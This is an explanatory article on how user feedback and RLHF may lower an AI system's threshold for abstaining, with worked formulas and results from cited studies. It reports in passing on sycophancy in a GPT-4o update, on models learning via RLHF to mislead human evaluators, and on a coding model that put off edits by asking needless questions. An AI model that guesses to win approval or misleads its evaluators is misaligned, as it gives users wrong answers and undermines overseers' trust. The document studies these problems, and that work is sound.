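# How user feedback can erode an AI system's threshold for saying "I don't know"

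## What an abstention threshold is and how user feedback can change it

Some AI systems reply "I don't know" when their chance of being right looks too low, which researchers call abstention. The abstention threshold is the probability of being correct below which a system abstains. Developers can deliberately set this threshold, but user feedback such as ratings, complaints and return visits also shapes commercial systems. If users dislike "I don't know", their feedback may gradually lower the threshold without anyone deciding to lower it. Whether this happens in practice is an open question.

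*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the choice between answering and abstaining. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open chatbot model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

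Suppose an ordinary user asks the same question and has no way to check the answer. "3 July" looks like a good answer, so the user moves on satisfied and perhaps clicks the thumbs-up. "I don't know" doesn't help the user and may get a thumbs-down. Each of these reactions is a satisfaction signal, meaning any user reaction that a developer uses to judge an answer. The false date is an unnoticed error, meaning a wrong answer that gets a good signal because the user believes it.

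Kalai and colleagues criticize benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, because most give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or an "I don't know". Guessing on these tests therefore never lowers a model's score. But benchmarks have an answer key, so a random guess at a birthday earns only 1/365 of a point on average, while a user who cannot check the same guess gives it full marks every time.

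People also tend to read a plain answer as a confident one. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 participants questions about obscure capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI's reply. Participants relied on plain openings ("The answer is...") nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that claimed certainty. After an opening like "I'm not sure", they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. The experiment didn't measure which replies participants liked, and someone who looks up an answer after a warning may well be grateful for the warning.

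### What abstention does not include

Abstention here means declining to give a definite answer because of uncertainty. A safety refusal has a different reason, since a system that declines to explain how to build a weapon may be certain of the answer. A hedge ("possibly 3 July, but I'm not certain") still gives the user a date. A clarifying question ("Which Adam Kalai do you mean?") postpones the answer, which makes sense when the question is incomplete.

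Much of the literature defines abstention differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, also counts hedges and safety refusals as abstention, but it gives separate scores and thresholds to three things: whether the question has an answer, how confident the model is in its reply, and whether the question and reply fit human values. A system abstains if any score falls below its threshold. Feedback could therefore erode the confidence threshold without changing the one for human values. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test of 20 language models, excludes safety refusals but counts caveats and clarifying replies. Because definitions vary, abstention rates from different studies are seldom comparable.

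### Threshold, coverage and selective risk

In a hypothetical example, an AI system faces ten questions. For each, it has a best answer and a confidence, which is its estimated probability that the answer is right.

| Questions | Confidence | Best answer right | With a 70% threshold | With a 45% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 75% | 3 of 4 | answers | answers |
| 5–6 | 50% | 1 of 2 | abstains | answers |
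| 7–10 | 25% | 1 of 4 | abstains | abstains |
| **Abstention rate** | | | 60% | 40% |
| **Coverage** | | | 40% | 60% |
| **Selective risk** | | | 25% (1 of 4) | 33% (2 of 6) |

The abstention rate is the share of questions on which the system abstains, and coverage is the share it answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the questions it answers. If the threshold drops from 70% to 45%, the system also answers questions 5 and 6, which gives the user one more right answer and one more wrong one. Whether that is an improvement, and where the threshold should be, depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

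The system in the table is also calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, three of the four answers at 75% confidence are correct, and so is one of the two at 50%. Without calibration, answers given at 70% confidence may be right more or less often than 70% of the time.

A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, can have an explicit threshold, which is a number that a developer can read and change. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes one that classifies users' reactions to a piece of work as approval or disapproval. Its developers chose 0.65, the lowest threshold that kept false approvals at or under 3%, and below that the classifier gives no verdict. On reactions held out from training, it gave a verdict 30% of the time, and 92% of those verdicts agreed with the teacher model that had supplied its training labels. In the terms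 above, coverage was 30% and selective risk was about 8%, if the teacher's labels were correct. Even with an explicit threshold, the error rate varied by type of task. When the developers left one type out of training and then tested on it, the classifier misclassified between 0.5% and 8.1% of disapprovals as approvals.

A chatbot's threshold is usually implicit in its weights (the values that training adjusts) and its prompt (the instructions it receives along with the question), so researchers have to infer it from behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four options and then with a fifth option for abstaining and an instruction to be careful. In the second round, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong and abstained on the other 56.6%. It therefore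 answered 43.4% of the questions (its coverage), and 31% of those answers were wrong (its selective risk). By comparing these choices with the model's confidence in the first round, they estimated that GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%.

The error rate was 31%, though calibrated answers above a 77% confidence threshold should be wrong less than a quarter of the time. The error rate was higher partly because the threshold is soft. A ten-point rise in confidence cut the probability of abstaining by only about 12 points, so many answers were given at confidence levels well below 77%.

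The wording of a prompt can affect how often a model abstains more than the threshold the prompt states. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of small open models to abstain below a given probability of being correct. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the mean abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The larger models that Kumaran and colleagues tested did abstain more when told to use a higher threshold, though one needed a reworded prompt before it responded properly. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence about where a model's threshold lies.

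### How feedback reaches the threshold

Most chatbots are trained partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and mark which they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a score. The chatbot then writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that this kind of training treats the predicted reward as the truth. If the people who made the comparisons disliked "I don't know", or failed to spot errors, the reward model reproduces those judgments and training pushes the chatbot toward answering when it should abstain, even if nobody ever mentions a threshold.

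User reactions can influence a model by three routes. The fastest is continuous training, in which a developer releases a version, collects live reactions to it, trains on them and releases the next. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete this way. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that releasing a version and gathering data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

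The same engineers write that this is unusual, and that most providers train on fixed data sets or judgements from paid labellers and release a new model every few months. In this periodic route, the developer collects preferences and then trains on them all at once. Those preferences can include users' own clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward.

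The third route is product decisions, which don't require training on feedback. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions to two groups of users and compares the results. If the version that guesses more often keeps more people coming back, the company releases it, along with its lower threshold. The result depends on what the company measures, and The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates became the key success metrics for ChatGPT. Prompt edits work even faster. One of Moon's models, after training in when to abstain, answered 1% of questions at a stated threshold of 0.75. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to 93–94%. A product team could add such a line because users complained about long replies, without considering its effect on abstention.

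### Why an abstention rate can fall

If the system in the table, with its threshold at 70%, goes from abstaining on 60% of questions to 40%, at least three things could have happened.

The system may have gained knowledge or a new tool. If web search lets it answer questions 5 and 6 correctly and with near certainty, it answers six questions and gets one wrong, so selective risk drops from 25% to 17%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from replacing a confidence filter on an open model with a separately trained component that checks the model's answers. Coverage on a set of trivia questions rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the error rate among answered questions fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The component better estimated which answers were right but added no facts.

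Or the questions may have changed. If users stop asking two of the obscure questions and ask two more of the 75% kind, coverage again reaches 60%, with selective risk still around 25%. Real question sets differ far more than this. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained almost perfectly on one set of unanswerable questions and hardly ever on another.

Another possibility is that the threshold has dropped to 45% and selective risk has risen to 33%. Only this case is threshold erosion, and only if nobody chose to lower the threshold. It isn't erosion if a developer lowers the threshold deliberately, for example for a pub-quiz app.

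An abstention threshold may drop because the system starts to accept lower confidence, or because its confidence inflates while its rule for when to answer stays the same. For example, if a system answers whenever it registers 75% confidence but only half of those answers are right, its actual threshold is 50%. Kumaran and colleagues showed that confidence and the rule are partly separable. When they artificially raised an internal confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, from its lowest setting to its highest, abstention fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. Changed confidence accounted for about two thirds of the effect, and a changed rule for about a quarter. Moon found that confidence also inflates in training. Models' overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 points on average during preference training, while their accuracy barely changed.

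Selective risk separates the three cases in the table, but a real update can combine them. If an update adds knowledge and also lowers the threshold, the error rate may not change. A steady abstention rate doesn't prove that the threshold has held either, because harder questions can lead to more abstentions and offset the effect of a lower threshold.

### The erosion hypothesis

The claim that user feedback erodes abstention thresholds is really a chain of four claims, and it fails if any one of them fails.

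1. Feedback ranks "I don't know" below an unnoticed error. The nearest evidence concerns hedges. Zhou and colleagues found that an open reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes such a bias as common among reward models. In the human comparisons behind that open reward model the tilt was much smaller: hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Users who can check answers, or who come back angry when a wrong one costs them something, might rank the two the other way round.

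2. Training moves the threshold accordingly. This is less obvious than it sounds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one family of open models after each stage of training and found that preference training mostly increased correct abstention. The decrease came later, with rewards for verifiably correct answers. Live feedback can also overshoot in the cautious direction: Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that a coding model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written.

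3. Small moves accumulate. A threshold that starts at 75% and loses half a point with every update reaches 50% after 50 updates. At one update every two hours that takes about four days; at five a year, roughly the pace of major GPT-4o updates up to May 2025, it takes ten years. The moves must also share a direction. If each one is half a point up or down at random, 50 updates typically leave the threshold within three or four points of where it began. And even a steady push has a natural stopping place, the implied threshold, which is the probability of being correct at which the feedback rewards answering and abstaining equally.

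4. Ordinary checks miss them. The closest documented case is about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, and not about abstention. OpenAI writes that the changes in its April 2025 update had each looked beneficial alone, that its offline evaluations generally looked good, and that the users in its A/B test seemed to like the result. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but no launch test tracked sycophancy. The company began withdrawing the update within four days of starting the rollout, so the failure was at least large enough to notice. A loss of half a point in an abstention threshold would be much harder to see.

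## Setting the threshold from the cost of a wrong answer

How much a half-point loss matters depends on the starting threshold, which should depend on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a system scores 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. If its best answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p)L points on average. That beats abstaining when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so the best threshold is t = L/(1 + L).

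| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average points for an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

To choose L, a developer compares the harm of a wrong answer with the benefit of a right one. If a right answer saves the user ten minutes of searching and a wrong one wastes half an hour, L is 3 and the system should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. If a wrong answer wastes an hour and a half, L is 9 and the threshold is 90%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that the harm depends on the question, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. They also note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, with a correct answer first,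 no answer second and a wrong answer last. Any penalty above zero fits that ranking, and so does any threshold between 0 and 100%.

The formula can also be used to find the penalty that a threshold t implies, which is t/(1 − t). When the threshold in the ten-question example fell from 70% to 45%, the implied penalty fell from 2.3 to 0.8. Small drops matter more at strict thresholds. A drop of half a percentage point lowers the implied penalty from 1 to 0.98 if the threshold starts at 50%, but from 99 to 66 if it starts at 99%. Erosion in small steps is therefore most worrying in systems that should almost never be wrong.

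The points don't have to be 1, 0 and −L. For any points, the threshold is (abstain − wrong)/(right − wrong). A scheme with 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer gives 75%, exactly like a penalty of 3. The same calculation gives the implied threshold when the points come from user reactions. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which Moon identifies as a misprint for 3. A penalty of 2 would give 67%.)

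### Chow's rule

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, whose 1957 paper on character recognition studied an option to reject an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a 2023 machine learning paper, credits the cost-based version to Chow's 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Under Chow's rule, a classifier finds the most probable category and rejects the input if that category's probability is below a threshold that depends on the relative costs of errors and rejections.

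Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds. Suppose raising the threshold from 70% to 71% makes a system reject another 2% of its questions. Its answers to those questions had about a 30% chance of being wrong, so the share of all questions it answers wrongly falls by about 0.6 percentage points. Adding up such steps gives the total error rate without anyone checking the answers. But both this calculation and the rule itself assume the system is calibrated.

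### Risk–coverage curves

A developer who can't put a number on L can start from a risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. If the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, risk falls as coverage falls.

The numbers in the table below come from Moon's study of small open models. Each model answered every question and then, in a fresh chat, judged whether its answer was correct. Moon used the probability each model assigned to "true" as a confidence score, corrected it with labelled questions, and applied a cut-off outside the model. The table shows the average results of 12 model versions, scaled to 1,000 questions, and the total points at each penalty.

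| Cut-off | Answered | Right | Wrong | Selective risk | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 470 | 530 | 53% | **470** | −60 | −1,120 | −4,300 |
| 0.5 | 460 | 327 | 133 | 29% | 327 | **194** | −72 | −870 |
| 0.75 | 170 | 139 | 31 | 18% | 139 | 108 | **46** | −140 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 10% | 36 | 32 | 24 | **0** |

In each column, the cut-off that the formula recommends scores best. These models had so little knowledge that, at a penalty of 9, even the best cut-off scored about the same as never answering. Adding knowledge to a model would lower its curve, reducing risk at the same coverage. Erosion instead moves a system along its existing curve, towards more coverage and more risk.

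### Choosing a point with a statistical guarantee

Selective classification is the study of systems that answer only some of their inputs. It offers a way to pick a point on the curve by setting a limit on the error rate. Moon traces the practice of comparing systems at equal coverage to this field, citing El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017).

Suppose the table shows one system's results on 1,000 labelled questions that were not used to train or calibrate it, and the developer will accept a selective risk of at most 25%. At the 0.75 cut-off, the system got 31 of 170 answers wrong, or 18%, but its true error rate could be higher and the result partly luck. If the true rate were 25%, 31 or fewer errors would occur only about 2% of the time, so the developer can rule out 25% with 95% confidence. With half as many questions, 15 or fewer errors in 85 answers would occur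 about 7% of the time, which is too often to rule out 25% at the same confidence level.

The more cut-offs a developer tests, the more likely it is that one passes by luck. One remedy is to fix the order of testing in advance, starting with the strictest cut-off and loosening it until one fails. Here 0.9 passes (if the true risk were 25%, four or fewer errors in 40 would happen 1.6% of the time), 0.75 passes and 0.5 fails, so the developer picks 0.75. The chance of approving a cut-off whose true risk is 25% or more stays below 5%.

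Conformal methods are a common approach for language models. They also use results on labelled questions to set a threshold, with the aim of keeping errors below a chosen rate. Moon cites Tayebati and colleagues (2025), who adapt such thresholds to the context.

All these guarantees assume that users' questions resemble the test questions. After release, the questions can get harder while the system's probabilities stay accurate, or the probabilities can become inaccurate. Only the second makes the threshold wrong. Suppose half of a system's answers have a 95% chance of being right and the other half 75%, for a selective risk of 15%. If users start asking harder questions and three quarters of the answers are now of the 75% kind, the risk rises to 20%. This breaks a promise to keep the risk at or below 15%, but at a penalty of 2 each answer is still worth giving, because the probabilities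 are still accurate.

The damage is greater when the same confidence score comes to correspond to a different probability of being correct. Moon calibrated the cut-off on trivia questions from TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, whose questions range from popular subjects to obscure ones. At a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had always abstained. When the cut-off was calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious, which did much less damage.

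The guarantee also holds on average across questions, so a system can meet a 25% limit overall and still be wrong most of the time on one topic. It applies only to the version the developer tested, because an update can change what a score of 0.75 means. The developer therefore has to repeat the test after an update, even if the cut-off stays the same.

### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks set L at 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, however uncertain the model is, because some answer always has a nonzero chance of being right and "I don't know" earns no credit. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" may still score only 3 or 4 out of 10, lower than a fair reply with factual errors, which scores 5 or 6.

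The researchers expect this to affect which models companies release, because developers select models by their scores. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it makes far more errors.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four leading models to test a safety measure called a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The check reduced errors in all four models, but it also cut accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for xAI's Grok 4, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject it.

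Their proposed fix is an "open rubric", which states the scoring in the question. In this experiment, each question included the credit for abstaining and an instruction to abstain if the probability of being correct was below a given threshold. The thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. With the rubric in place, the consistency check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, models were instructed never to abstain, so the check picked the better of the two answers.

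The models' scores without the check were less encouraging. A system that always abstains would score 0 in the last three columns of the table.

| Average points per question | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

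(The article names GPT-5, but *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to its code, lists GPT-5.2.)

The models responded to the rubric by abstaining more at higher thresholds in all cases except one, but they didn't abstain enough. At a penalty of 9, a model needs nine right answers to make up for one wrong one. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score of the four models at that penalty, −1.01, which means it was wrong on between 11% and 20% of all questions.

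Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold, so ordinary questions without a rubric are more realistic. These questions matter most for threshold erosion because they reveal the model's default threshold. The published scores allow a rough estimate of it. With no rubric, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1% of questions, Grok 4 on 4%, GPT-5 on 7% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 33%. When Claude was instructed never to abstain, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. If its other answers stayed the same, it guessed correctly on only about a quarter of the questions it would have declined, so declining them made sense whenever the penalty for a wrong answer was above about 0.4.

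### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues interpret a negative score as overconfidence, but a model could also get one if its confidence is accurate and it fails to compare that confidence with the threshold. Moon, an independent researcher, designed the November 2026 study to separate the possible causes. To follow a stated threshold, a model must have the option to abstain, have a usable probability estimate, and compare that estimate with the threshold.

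The 12 versions in the study came from four families of fully open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. From each family, Moon took the version after training on example replies, the version after preference training and the final release. The models answered 1,000 short questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, with the same threshold wording Kalai and colleagues used. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored 0.23 to 1.08 points per question lower than a system that always abstains.

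The stated threshold hardly mattered when the "I abstain" line described earlier was included. Without that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had the wrong effect, lowering the average abstention rate by 5.5 points, from 24% to 19%.

Moon also looked at individual questions. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 0.5, it should also decline it at 0.9, because a chance of being right that is below 0.5 is also below 0.9. Across five thresholds, the models broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and the final OLMo 3 did so on 40%. Poor knowledge can't explain these reversals. Either the models ignored the threshold, or changing it also changed how confident they were.

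In another test, the models didn't have to estimate anything. Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.04. The final OLMo 3 did best of the 12. As the stated threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%, the probability at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain rose from 55% to 64% to 68%, less than half as much as it should have.

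Small changes in wording affected the abstention rate far more. At the same 0.75 threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and stating it as a points penalty produced 24%. The instruction "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'", which includes no number, produced 55%.

Bigger models may do better. Moon also tested eight other open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one of them, OLMo 2 32B, scored 0.33 points per question more than it would have by always abstaining. But with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than five percentage points in all eight. The four leading models in the SimpleQA experiment were more responsive, though their scores were still negative at high penalties. Even a responsive model can abstain too often. Moon points out that in the experiments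 by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when its stated threshold was 10%. The questions had four options, so GPT-4o should have answered all of them, since even a random guess is right 25% of the time.

Writing "answer only if you are at least 75% sure" into a prompt may make the system more cautious, but it doesn't set the system's threshold to 75%. To learn the instruction's effect, the developer would need to try several numbers in the exact prompt that users will get, check that coverage falls as the number rises, and compare the accuracy of the answers with the threshold. The developer would need to repeat this test after any edit to the prompt, even one about length or tone.

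### Three ways to implement a threshold

| Method | Where to read the threshold | What later training can move |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | In the prompt, though the model may not follow it | The model's response to the rule |
| Trained behaviour | Only in the model's answers to test questions | The threshold itself |
| Cut-off on a confidence score | In the code | The meaning of the score |

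A rule in the prompt is the easiest to read but the least informative, because its wording can stay the same through years of updates while the model's behaviour changes. In Moon's comparison of training stages, OLMo 3 became more cautious under an identical 0.75 rule. It abstained on 48% of questions before preference training and 70% after it, and its score improved from −0.79 to −0.28. In the other three families, abstention changed by five points or less. A developer who read only the prompt would have missed the change in OLMo 3, and would also miss a fall in abstention.

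A model trained to abstain doesn't give an explicit confidence score to compare with a threshold. To test whether such a model could still follow a stated threshold, Moon trained the final OLMo 3 to answer only when its corrected confidence exceeded the threshold in the prompt, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold it had not seen in training, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. A version trained on four thresholds behaved more sensibly, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. Both versions almost stopped abstaining when the prompt asked for a short reply, as described earlier for the first.

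That result comes from one training method on one small model. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher than always abstaining would have at the unseen 0.75 threshold. Moon also cites Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), whose models, each trained for one specific penalty, did better than an external cut-off when penalties were high. Training can therefore produce good abstention, but every later round of training adjusts the same weights, so abstention could degrade unnoticed unless the developer measures it each time.

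Training can't change a cut-off set outside the model, and raising the cut-off can never increase coverage. In Moon's comparison, the cut-off clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. With the line, the models answered 7–9% of questions whatever the threshold, compared with 46% with the cut-off. At 0.75 there was no clear difference. The cut-off takes more compute, because the model has to judge each answer in a second query, and it needs labelled questions to correct the scores. On the final OLMo 3 at 0.75, it did worse than always abstaining when Moon used 100 labelled questions, and better with 200.

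Its weak point is the confidence score. If the 9.3-point rise in overconfidence during preference training carried over to this score, answers at a cut-off of 0.75 would be right only about 66% of the time, and the effective penalty would drop from 3 to 1.9 with no change in the code. But this kind of drift is fairly easy to correct. Moon found that the models' inflated probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, and a simple rescaling restored most of their calibration. A developer could therefore undo most of such a shift by recalibrating the score after every update, using fresh labelled questions that resemble the ones users ask.

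## Working out which threshold user satisfaction rewards

User feedback also penalizes wrong answers, although nobody chooses the size of the penalty. To find the implied threshold, the developer replaces the chosen points behind the L/(1 + L) rule with points from users' reactions.

Suppose a satisfied user gives an answer +1, whether it is right or contains an error the user didn't notice. A user who notices an error gives −b, and a user who gets "I don't know" gives −c. Users notice an error with probability d.

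A wrong answer then earns +1 with probability 1 − d and −b with probability d, which averages 1 − d(1 + b). If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p + (1 − p)(1 − d(1 + b)) = 1 − (1 − p)d(1 + b).

Abstaining earns −c, so answering pays when

p > 1 − (1 + c)/(d(1 + b)).

The right-hand side is the implied threshold. If it is negative, answering always pays, even when the system is certain to be wrong.

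| b (noticed error) | c ("I don't know") | d (share of errors noticed) | Average for a wrong answer | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |

The fourth row differs from the third only in that users miss 40% of errors. The threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.17, although these users never punish "I don't know". The missed errors get the same score as correct answers, which raises the average for a wrong answer from −1 to −0.2. If users also mildly dislike "I don't know", the threshold falls to 0.

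Complaints could make up for the errors users miss, but only if they were very harsh. To keep the threshold at 0.75 when c is 0, d(1 + b) has to equal 4. If users catch 60% of errors, the penalty for a noticed error must be 5.7 times the reward for a good answer, and if they catch 30%, it must be 12.3 times. A developer who counts a thumbs-up as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1 has set b to 1, so answering always has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" once users miss more than half of the errors.

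The share of errors that users notice also depends on the question. Someone who runs code quickly finds out if it crashes, but someone who asks for a stranger's birthday may never learn that the date was wrong. With b at 3 and c at 0, the implied threshold is 0.75 if users catch every error and 0 if they catch a quarter of them. The same feedback could train a system to be careful about code and guess at birthdays, and an average over all topics would hide the difference.

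### Ten updates as an illustration

Suppose a system starts with a threshold of 0.75, its users' reactions imply a threshold of 0.17, and each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The one-tenth rate is an assumption. The first update lowers the threshold by 0.06, and each later one lowers it by less. After 10 updates the threshold is near 0.37, and after 20 it is near 0.24.

In the ten-question example, with its confidence levels of 75%, 50% and 25%, the system would still abstain on 60% of the questions after five updates, so little of this would be visible at first. At the sixth update, the threshold would drop below 0.5 and the abstention rate would fall to 40%. At the nineteenth, the threshold would drop below 0.25, and the system would answer all ten questions and get half of them wrong.

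The system's threshold stops drifting when it reaches the implied threshold, so it can rise as well as fall. If users catch every error and score each one −3, a system that starts at 0.5 would reach 0.66 after ten updates. Whether feedback erodes a threshold therefore depends on b, c, d and the starting threshold.

### How users rate "I don't know"

The largest set of votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see two models' replies to the same prompt and pick the better one or call a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand, then trained a classifier to sort the rest by whether the model answered and, if it didn't, why. The classifier was right on 88% of the labelled replies held out from training.

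| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with a caveat about the model's limits | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Refusal for lack of information or ability | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Voters disliked both kinds of refusal, but they disliked ethical refusals more. After adjusting for the competing models and for the length and relevance of the replies, Pasch found that refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's chance of winning by 37 percentage points, while refusing for lack of information or ability cut it by 21. Answering with a caveat cut it by about 10.

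The third row is the closest to abstention, but it also includes replies such as "I do not have access to real time data" to a question about the price of gold, where the model lacks a tool and isn't deciding whether to give an uncertain answer. Arena voters also see a rival reply next to each refusal, which most chatbot users don't. And because Pasch didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, we can't use the votes to compare "I don't know" with an error, the comparison that sets the implied threshold.

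Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) made that comparison directly in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, on subjects such as whether cracking your knuckles is harmful. Some of the AI's answers were correct and others contained errors the researchers had planted. In four of the five groups, the AI also declined to answer two or four of the questions. It either said only "I'm unable to answer that question" or added that it had found too little or conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

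Because the ratings put all three outcomes on one scale, they give an implied threshold through the general formula, (abstain − wrong)/(right − wrong).

| Group | Right answer | Wrong answer | "Unable to answer" | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 18 declined, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | −2.3 |
| 2 of 18 declined, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | −1.4 |
| 4 of 18 declined, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | −2.5 |
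| 4 of 18 declined, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | −2.4 |

All four thresholds are far below zero. A system trained on these ratings would do best by answering every question, including those it was sure to get wrong. Giving a reason for declining raised the rating when the AI seldom declined, but that rating would have to rise another 1.1 points just to match the rating for a wrong answer. To produce a threshold of 0.75, it would have to reach about 3.6, nearly as high as the rating for a correct answer.

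The participants had some sense of which answers were wrong, since they rated the accuracy of those at about 3.1 out of 5 and the right ones at about 3.9, yet they still preferred a doubtful answer to none. But they had no use for the information, so the wrong answers did them no harm. Someone who acts on a wrong answer about a drug or a tax deadline has more reason to be angry, which would raise b. The participants' stated opinions were also milder than their ratings. When the researchers asked whether they would rather get some answer than none, the average was 3.03, in the middle of the scale.

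Ratings and votes record what users think of a reply, but a company may care more about whether they stay. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public logs of conversations with 15 models to estimate how refusals affect this. A model that produces its replies partly at random will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer a nearly identical one, so Kireyev could compare what users did next. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and data set with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

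Kireyev studied only prompts that a moderation filter rated at least slightly risky, so most of these refusals probably had little to do with uncertainty. The method could also be used on "I don't know", and Kireyev suggests hedging as one extension. The results also suggest that a developer who treats further messages as a sign of satisfaction could mistake frustration for success. For one GPT-3.5 model, the estimate was positive, though too imprecise to rule out no effect, and Kireyev attributes it to persistent users who retried the request that the model had refused.

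### How often users notice errors

Training can itself make errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct, before and after the model had gone through RLHF. RLHF didn't make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people approved wrong outputs by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

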